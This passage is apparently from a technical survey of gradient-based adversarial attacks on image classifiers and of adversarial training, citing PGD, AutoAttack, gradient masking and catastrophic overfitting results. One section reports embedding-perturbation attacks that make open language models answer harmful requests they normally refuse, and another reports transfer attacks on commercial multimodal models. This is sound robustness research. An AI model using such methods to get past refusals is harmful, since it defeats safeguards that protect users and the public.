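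On average, though, the schedule mattered less than the loss. With cross-entropy, the fixed-step version that was most often the best of the six left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching that fixed-step version to the margin loss lowered the average to 50.42%.

### Does the step need the sign?

Using the raw gradient in line 3 instead of its sign usually makes L∞ attacks weaker, even though taking the sign discards the sizes of the gradient's entries. Yang and colleagues argue that this is partly because of the clipping after each step. Suppose one pixel's raw steps add up to ten times the limit and another's barely exceed it. Clipping puts both at the limit, and one small step in the opposite direction then moves both away from it.

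Raw gradient descent (RGD), an alternative to projected gradient descent, keeps a hidden perturbation that it never clips. At each step it clips a copy, computes the gradient at that copy and adds the gradient to the hidden perturbation. Only the final result has to meet the budget. The table gives results for seven-step attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

| Update | Robust accuracy | Pixel values at the limit |
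|---|---|---|
| Signed steps, clipped each time | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw steps, clipped each time | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw steps, hidden perturbation (RGD) | 42.88% | 70.6% |

RGD found more errors with fewer pixel values at the limit, so pushing every pixel value to the limit can't be the whole reason signed steps succeed. Yang and colleagues support their account with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the gain from a step in networks with one hidden layer. The bound grows with the size of the step, but this doesn't show that larger steps produce larger gains.

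Seven-step RGD beat signed PGD on 17 of 19 combinations of network and budget and tied on the other two, but it never led by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Its lead shrank as the number of steps rose to 20. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps, accuracy fell by at most a third of a percentage point on 11 networks.

Taking the sign of the gradient is therefore optional, but it makes the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients vary so much in size that Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to 30,000 or more for RGD, while for signed PGD they tried only seven, between 0.2ε and 2ε. The sign is worth keeping in an attack meant to run on unfamiliar networks without tuning.

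### Staying inside the set without projection

The Frank-Wolfe method avoids projection altogether. At each step, it finds the point v in the allowed set that maximises g · v, which is the linear problem from the previous section, and moves part of the way there:

δ ← (1 − η)δ + ηv, with η between 0 and 1.

An average of two points in a convex set is also in the set, so the result always meets the budget. For L∞, v is ε · sign(g), so the method averages a series of FGSM perturbations. In the first worked example, the standard weights of 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/3 give (0.1, −0.1) after one step and about (0.1, 0.087) after five, when the gain is 0.117. Further steps approach the best corner but never reach it, while PGD reaches it in five steps.

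*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) presents this caution as an advantage. It argues that projection tends to leave PGD's perturbations at or near the edge of the allowed set, while Frank-Wolfe can find smaller ones. That helps someone who wants a small perturbation, but in the fixed-budget problem all perturbations within ε count equally, so finding smaller ones is no reason to expect more errors.

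Frank-Wolfe is better suited to sparse attacks. With an L1 budget and no pixel limits, v has one nonzero coordinate, so T steps from zero change at most T coordinates. *SAIF* (2022) uses Frank-Wolfe partly for this property. It also says that avoiding projection prevents the poor solutions common in PGD, but this seems too strong, because Frank-Wolfe follows the same local gradients and can also end at a local maximum.

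### The argument that PGD is a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as any first-order attack, their term for an attack that relies only on gradients.

Their main evidence came from five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Around each image they ran PGD from 10⁵ random starting points, continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together with no outliers, for both normally and adversarially trained networks. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set would be, and the loss dipped along the line from one to another, so PGD had found many separate maxima of similar height.

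They inferred from this that other first-order attacks would not find much higher maxima, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist every gradient-based attack. One of their tests is consistent with this, since their MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the loss from Carlini and Wagner. But both attacks used PGD to search, so the test compared two losses rather than two search methods.

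The same limitation affects the 10⁵ restarts, which show only where PGD ends up. There may be higher maxima that it rarely reaches. If none of 10⁵ random starts leads to a higher maximum, then probably fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points do. This is a weak constraint in high dimensions. On MNIST, for example, the points where all 784 pixels fall in a given half of their allowed range make up only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but thought they would be hard to find with first-order methods.

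### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A second objection concerns the loss. The input gradient of cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum over i ≠ y of p_i∇z_i,

where ∇z_i is the input gradient of logit i. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. If the correct logit leads by 110, for instance, the other probabilities are around 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move.

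A network can reach this state without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions but greatly increases its confidence in them. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value, and showed that dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. Without this rescaling, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on unperturbed images to 79.67%. Their strongest evaluation reduced it to 40.22%.

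They therefore proposed a loss that is unaffected by scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves it there. The loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It needs at least three classes. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

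Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted DLR attacks left a lower accuracy than untargeted ones in 35 of 36 cases. One network's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The three-class example of Xia and colleagues shows why this can happen: an untargeted loss may push the input towards a class that is not the easiest to reach.

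### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks, with no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that treats the decision boundary as locally flat, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

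An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The sequence was tested on 49 networks from published defences, excluding those with random components, and the results were compared with the accuracy reported in the original papers. The last column below gives each attack's largest shortfall against the best of the four on any one network.

| Attack | Networks below the reported accuracy | Largest shortfall |
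|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

AutoAttack as a whole gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

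On these results, the universality claim was nearly right for a network trained against PGD but badly wrong for some other defences. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained had a published accuracy of 47.04% under attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 44.75%, and the full sequence reduced it to 44.04%. Better-tuned PGD therefore accounts for most of the gap, and three very different attacks lowered accuracy by only another 0.7 points. Another CIFAR-10 network, however, had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% with targeted DLR.

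Of the four attacks, Square Attack reduced accuracy the most on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied for the most on the ninth. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. Some inputs therefore have adversarial examples within the budget that well-tuned PGD with two different losses fails to find. This doesn't strictly contradict the conjecture, because Square Attack isn't a first-order method.

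### What has changed by 2026

AutoAttack is still the default for evaluating robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. PGD alone can overestimate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

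Some researchers cut it down because it takes so much computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, reduces the 100 steps to 40 and tests on a quarter of the images. The paper argues that vulnerable inputs usually fail early and that extra steps rarely break the others. This may hold for the models it tested, but dropping an attack can only raise the measured accuracy on a given set of images or leave it unchanged, so the results aren't directly comparable with the public ranking.

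Croce and Hein built a version of AutoAttack for L1 budgets from their corrected PGD, FAB and an adapted Square Attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack called BETA, which raises the margin of each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. It reports that BETA matches AutoAttack's accuracy figures using an ordinary optimiser without restarts. This suggests that much of AutoAttack's strength comes from its targeted losses and less from its step-size schedule.

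The most direct challenge comes from Scionis and colleagues, who object that AutoAttack does not indicate how far its result may be from the worst case and has no way to trade computation for accuracy. They select sets of minimum-norm attacks to fit a chosen number of forward and backward passes, and score each set by how close its curve of robust accuracy against ε is to the lowest curve their whole pool of attacks can produce. On 13 defences not used in the selection, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 for L2 with 4,000 passes, on all 13 for L1 with 12,000 passes, and on up to 10 for L∞, where PGD is most common. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at its usual budget. The score covers all values of ε, which suits minimum-norm attacks, so it is weaker evidence about which method finds more errors at a single ε.

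*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares image classifiers using FGSM and PGD instead of the stronger AutoAttack, because AutoAttack reduces almost every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. However, those models really are that vulnerable, and running AutoAttack with a smaller budget would separate them without overstating their robustness.

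## How much more multi-step attacks find, and where one-step attacks do better

Extra gradient steps help an attack a lot on networks with ordinary training, and less on networks trained against PGD. On some defences, a multi-step attack with standard settings misses most of the errors within the budget, and only a much longer search or a corrected gradient finds them.

### White-box comparisons at equal budget

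In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3 networks trained normally on ImageNet. The one-step FGSM attack gave error rates of 63% to 69% at budgets between 2/255 and 32/255. An iterative attack that repeatedly stepped towards the least likely class gave an error rate of more than 99% at 16/255.

These two attacks differ in their loss as well as their number of steps, so a single step towards the least likely class makes a fairer comparison. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was about 78%.

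| Budget | Steps in the iterative attack | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after the iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 or 3 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 20 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

The extra steps lowered accuracy by 7.5 points at the smallest budget and by almost 29 at the largest. Kurakin and colleagues used more steps for larger budgets, so the table doesn't show how much of this increase came from the steps and how much from the budget. The single-step attack was slightly less effective at 16/255 than at 8/255. A perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, because it allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

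Extra steps helped less when the attack raised the loss for the correct class. At 16/255, FGSM gave one of these networks an error rate of 65%, and 20 steps of the basic iterative method gave 78%. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) reported success rates of 72.3% for the one-step attack and 100% for the iterative one on the same architecture. The 78% therefore probably reflects the earlier paper's settings rather than a limit on what untargeted attacks can find.

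On networks that have trained against PGD, one step comes closer to the multi-step result. Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies for their two networks, at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST:

| Attack | Gradients per image | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% | – |
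| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | – | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | – | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | – | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | – | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM caused three quarters of the accuracy drop that 20-step PGD did, with a twentieth of the gradient computations. On MNIST, it caused only a third of the drop from the longest attack. The MNIST perturbation budget is nearly ten times as large, so FGSM's linear approximation has to hold over a much greater distance.

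### Diminishing returns and convergence

Attacks gain less from each additional gradient. The first 40 gradients lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 5.6 points, the next 60 lowered it by 1.4, and going from 800 to 2,000 lowered it by another 1.1. Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss during 20 runs of PGD on single images. It rose quickly, then levelled off after a small number of steps.

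An attack has converged when more computation no longer changes its result. A flat loss curve is necessary but not sufficient evidence of this, because PGD can jump back and forth across a peak or settle at a poor local maximum. A more reliable check is whether robust accuracy changes with the number of steps, the step size and the starting point. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy did not fall significantly below the 20-step figure. AutoAttack later lowered their network's accuracy by only a few more points.

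Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, needed between 100 and 10,000 attack iterations, depending on the defence. They object to evaluations that cap attacks below several thousand iterations. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another but succeeds equally often, the first model is no more robust.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

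More steps are of little use under gradient masking, when a defence's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples that nevertheless exist. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes this unavoidable, and they describe three causes:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or suffers from numerical errors.
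- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random changes to the input or the network, so one gradient reflects only one random draw.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence feeds the output of one network computation into the next many times, and the gradient shrinks or grows until it is unusable.

They also list five warning signs. In each, an attack fails to benefit from an advantage that ought to help it:

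- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the model's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on perturbation size fails on some inputs. With unlimited changes, an attacker could replace the image altogether.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
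- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The first sign can arise from a small bump in the loss. Suppose that changing one pixel by 0.02 raises the loss by 0.02, changing it by 0.05 lowers the loss below its starting value, and changing it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixel by the full 0.1 in one step and raises the loss by 0.3. PGD with steps of 0.01 from the original image climbs the bump and stays there. With a random start beyond the dip, PGD would also reach the 0.3 increase.

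Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues combined ten gradients at every step, each from a fresh random draw, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

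Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, an operation with no useful derivative. With adversarial training added, it had 80% accuracy under its designers' own iterative attack but 67% against examples computed on a different model, which was the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they list for adversarial training alone. The designers' attack already took multiple steps, so its weakness was the gradient it used.

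Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs might miss some cases of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise. The list can also give false alarms. For example, the undefended ImageNet network showed the fifth sign under a one-step attack when the budget grew from 8/255 to 16/255, because the attack was crude. A sign is good evidence that an attack needs improvement, but the evaluator still has to find out why.

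Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, and AutoAttack follows the same rule. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the model has 50% accuracy against each attack, but its robust accuracy is zero.

### Defences that fell to a longer search

Some defences leave usable gradients but make the loss so uneven that most searches get stuck. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of inputs. Adversarial logit pairing uses an image and its attacked version. Kannan et al. reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Clean logit pairing uses two ordinary images, so training takes much less computation. A related method, logit squeezing, keeps the logits small.

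Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with these methods and attacked them with more steps, larger steps and many more restarts. Their MNIST results, at a budget of 0.3, show why one standard PGD run is not enough:

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
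|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The longest attack, which used up to two million gradients per image, removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the two low-compute defenses. The adversarially trained network kept most of its robustness. The attack in the middle column changes both the number of steps and their size, so its results don't show the effect of extra steps alone. Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching over both settings and restarting the attack.

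They also recorded the final loss from 10,000 restarts on individual images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above ln 10, or about 2.3. Above this level, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability, and the network misclassifies the image. An evaluator who tried 20 restarts could easily have counted such an image as robust.

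Adversarial logit pairing gave mixed results. A network that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had 31.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 3.6% under PGD with 400 larger steps and 100 restarts. On MNIST, however, a network trained with this method kept 88.9% accuracy, about as much as an adversarially trained one. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, though far less than its designers claimed.

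Their results include another false alarm for masking. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, beat the standard PGD run on every MNIST network that had any robustness left. It reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 95.2% for PGD. PGD did worse because its standard settings were too weak. The network held up quite well against the longest attack, although the second warning sign, applied mechanically, would suggest masking.

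### Transfer to a model the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker without access to a target model's gradients can compute perturbations on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope they also fool the target. In early experiments, one-step attacks worked better than multi-step attacks for this purpose.

Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images at 16/255 and tested them on independently trained networks. Two of the networks were Inception v3 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The table gives results for perturbations computed on one of these two and tested on the other.

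| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Transfer rate | Error rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class attack | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rate counts only perturbations that made the surrogate misclassify an image it had classified correctly, while the last column counts all 1,000 images. FGSM led the basic iterative method by ten points in transfer rate and by one point in the last column.

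The filter probably favours FGSM, because an image that a single step can push across the surrogate's decision boundary is likely to be close to the target's boundary too. The basic iterative method also succeeds on harder images, which lower its average. The last column is the relevant one for an attacker who can send every image.

The last column also includes the roughly 22% of images that the target gets wrong without any attack. The least-likely-class attack therefore added only about ten percentage points of error on the target, even though it fooled the surrogate almost every time.

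FGSM kept its advantage in some comparisons. Its lead in unfiltered error ranged from one to ten percentage points across all 12 ordered pairs of networks, and the pair in the table had the smallest lead. The lead was larger in top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. For the pair in the table, top-5 error was 28% with FGSM and 17% with the basic iterative method.

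### Overfitting to the surrogate

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's weights. Dong and colleagues developed this idea, arguing that FGSM "underfits" because its linear approximation becomes inaccurate over a large step, while an iterative attack follows the surrogate's loss so closely that it ends at a local maximum the target doesn't share.

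Their remedy is to accumulate gradients over the whole run:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α · sign(m),

where m starts at zero, μ controls how much weight past gradients keep, and α is the budget divided by the number of steps. Dividing g by its L1 norm stops one unusually large gradient from dominating. With μ = 0, the method is the ordinary iterative attack.

Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, in arbitrary units. The ordinary attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, so the pixel moves up four times and reaches its limit. If the reversals are specific to the surrogate and the overall direction is common to both models, the perturbation made with μ = 1 should transfer better.

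The results fit this account. The table shows success rates for perturbations computed on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

The iterative attack with momentum had the highest transfer success in all 24 combinations of surrogate and target that Dong and colleagues tested. FGSM beat the plain iterative attack in ten of the twelve combinations with normally trained targets. Both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target.

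The length of the perturbations may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, but an iterative attack that takes T steps of size ε/T leaves a pixel short of its limit whenever the gradient at that pixel changes sign. FGSM's perturbation therefore usually has a greater L2 length under the same L∞ budget. Momentum keeps many of these sign changes from reversing the step, so it makes the perturbation longer as well as steadier.

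The early advantage of FGSM also depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations from an independently trained copy, which had also been trained against PGD. Accuracy was 67.0% under FGSM and 64.2% under seven-step PGD, so the multi-step attack transferred slightly better. With a normally trained surrogate, neither attack lowered accuracy much, leaving it at 85.6% under FGSM and 86.0% under PGD.

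### What later transfer benchmarks find

By 2023, research on transfer had moved to multi-step attacks with added protection against overfitting. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compares more than 30 methods under the same conditions. Some randomly change the input before computing each gradient. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses the plain iterative attack as its baseline because that attack has no features designed for transfer.

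Extra steps usually help these newer attacks. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), success rates for most attacks rose with the number of iterations and flattened after about 20 to 30. If extra steps simply caused overfitting, success rates should have fallen, at least for attacks without protection against it.

Harder tasks can benefit from many more steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept both images and text. Each attack tries to make the model treat one image as another, and each model was tested on 100 image pairs. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% after 100 iterations to 85.5% after 300, with gains on all six models. It then fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. The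 difference between 300 and 500 is six attacks out of 600, too few to show that the longer run is worse. Going past 300 iterations had no clear benefit, but the results show no sign of the steep loss of transfer that Kurakin and colleagues saw.

### Cost per successful attack

Comparing attacks by number of iterations can be misleading, because one iteration may take much longer in one attack than in another. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and argues that researchers should compare transfer attacks by running time. In its experiments, some attacks ran for more iterations when all were given equal time, and they succeeded more often than in the usual comparison by iterations.

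One-step attacks have an advantage in running time when the goal is to collect as many successes as possible. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) measured this on language models in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They tried to make the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse by perturbing the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. The table gives results for two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B.

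| Attack | Qwen3 success rate | Qwen3 successes per second | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 2 successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.6% | 0.65 | 18.6% | 1.37 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 16.5% | 0.42 | 39.3% | 1.44 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 32.4% | 0.33 | 41.4% | 0.61 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 35.6% | 0.18 | 49.3% | 0.36 |

On Qwen3, ten steps found almost three times as many successes as FGSM from the same prompts, but FGSM found more than three times as many per second. On Llama 2, adding a second step doubled both the running time and the success rate, so the two attacks found about as many successes per second. Their confidence intervals overlap widely. Ciosek and colleagues also replaced the computed gradient with a prediction from the model's internal activations, which gave many more successes per second but usually a lower success rate.

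Successes per second is a useful measure when inputs are plentiful and it doesn't matter which ones succeed, such as when collecting adversarial examples in bulk. But it measures robustness poorly, because an attack can score well by succeeding quickly on easy inputs and stopping early on the rest.

An evaluator who needs an answer for every input can still save time by running FGSM first and using the multi-step attack only on the inputs where FGSM fails. FGSM has a 65% error rate on the undefended ImageNet network, so combining it with a 20-step attack would take an average of 1 + 0.35 × 20 = 8 gradients per image instead of 20. On Qwen3, where FGSM rarely succeeds, the same approach with a ten-step attack would reduce the average only from 10 gradients to about 9.7.

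## Training models against one-step and multi-step attacks

The number of attack steps largely determines how long adversarial training takes and also affects what the network learns. A network trained against attacks that take a single gradient step can end up with no robustness to a ten-step attack.

### What the attack adds to training time

Training against a K-step attack takes K + 1 forward-backward passes for each batch of inputs, K for the attack and one for the weight update. Ordinary training takes one pass, one-step training takes two, and ten-step training takes 11. Ten-step training therefore takes about 5.5 times as much computation as one-step training, although the attack alone takes ten times as much.

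The difference in running time can be smaller. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with more than 20 methods, using the same network and schedule for each. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954, or 3.5 times as long.

A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this to avoid running a separate attack. It trains on each batch several times in a row and uses the gradients from each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

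### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks on batches of 32 ImageNet images, half of them perturbed by one step towards the least likely class. They drew a new budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained with a fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The table shows accuracy at 16/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
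|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class attack | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training almost eliminated the damage from the one-step attack and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images by less than one percentage point. But it gave practically no protection against the iterative attacks, and accuracy under the basic iterative method was slightly lower than without the training. There was some benefit only at small perturbation budgets, such as 2/255, where accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack rose from 23.3% to 29.1%.

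Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but they gained no robustness and lost accuracy on unperturbed images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later got multi-step training to work on the much smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM instead, the network was more accurate on FGSM examples at 8/255 (88.7%) than on unperturbed images (76.6%). A real attack can't make a task easier, so the perturbations must have contained information about the correct labels.

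FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation depends on the label. In the running example, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM adds (−ε, ε) to every input of one class and (ε, −ε) to every input of the other, so the perturbation reveals the class. A deep network's perturbations vary from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe they are still regular enough for the network to learn to exploit them during training. They call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an adversarial example correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't.

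The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the least-likely-class step, which never uses the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unperturbed images and 73.4% with perturbations of size 8/255. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is less predictable. It is easy to overlook on MNIST, where an FGSM-trained classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

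A one-step attack can be poor for training even if it doesn't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with a version of FGSM that uses the predicted class instead. The network's accuracy on FGSM examples at 8/255 was only 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training and 76.2% for one trained with the one-step least-likely-class attack.

### Lowering the loss by weakening the attack

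Tramèr and colleagues identified a more general problem. One-step training replaces the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations with the loss at a single point:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y).

The perturbation δ_FGSM depends on the weights θ, so training can make this average small in two ways. The network can become robust to every allowed perturbation, or its loss can curve so sharply near the data that FGSM picks a harmless perturbation while damaging ones remain. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted.

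In the earlier example, moving one coordinate by t raises the loss by 2t − 10t². With a budget of 0.2, FGSM moves the full 0.2 and leaves the loss unchanged, so one-step training has nothing to correct. Moving by only 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.1, but one-step training never uses that perturbation.

After one-step training, the one-step attack's share of the iterative attack's loss fell from 19% to 7% on Inception v3, which fits this account. On Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8%. The average size of Inception v3's input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flat loss near the data can't explain the drop. The gradient grew but became a worse guide to where the loss was high.

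One-step training also made perturbations computed on the trained network less effective against other networks. With the least-likely-class step at 16/256, perturbations from the one-step-trained Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those from an ordinary Inception v3. The trained network itself had an error rate of 26.6% on its own perturbations and 36.3% on those from Inception v4. The higher error rate under the transferred attack is a warning sign of gradient masking.

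As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken these perturbations by changing its own gradients. The method is meant to protect against transferred attacks, a more modest aim than robustness to an attacker who knows the network's weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting

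In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a network trained on one-step attacks can stay robust to multi-step attacks for many epochs, or passes through the training data, and then suddenly lose that robustness. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, doesn't show in the training loss because the network still resists the one-step attack.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives a definition that anyone can apply to a training log:

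- Accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- It stays below 10% for the next three epochs.
- Accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%.

In Pan's FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The collapse took about 75 batches, based on weights saved every 25 batches. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose during the collapse, from 73% to 80% in one 100-batch interval.

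A short multi-step attack can fail to reveal that a network is vulnerable. Accuracy against an attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. The three steps add up to only 6/255, which is less than the full perturbation budget.

The collapse also affects some images earlier than others. Of the images that the network classified robustly beforehand, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with the smallest margins tended to become vulnerable first, and the order was partly the same in a second, independent training run.

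### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong, Rice and Kolter's remedy is to begin each attack at a random point in the allowed set:

1. Draw noise η for each pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + η.
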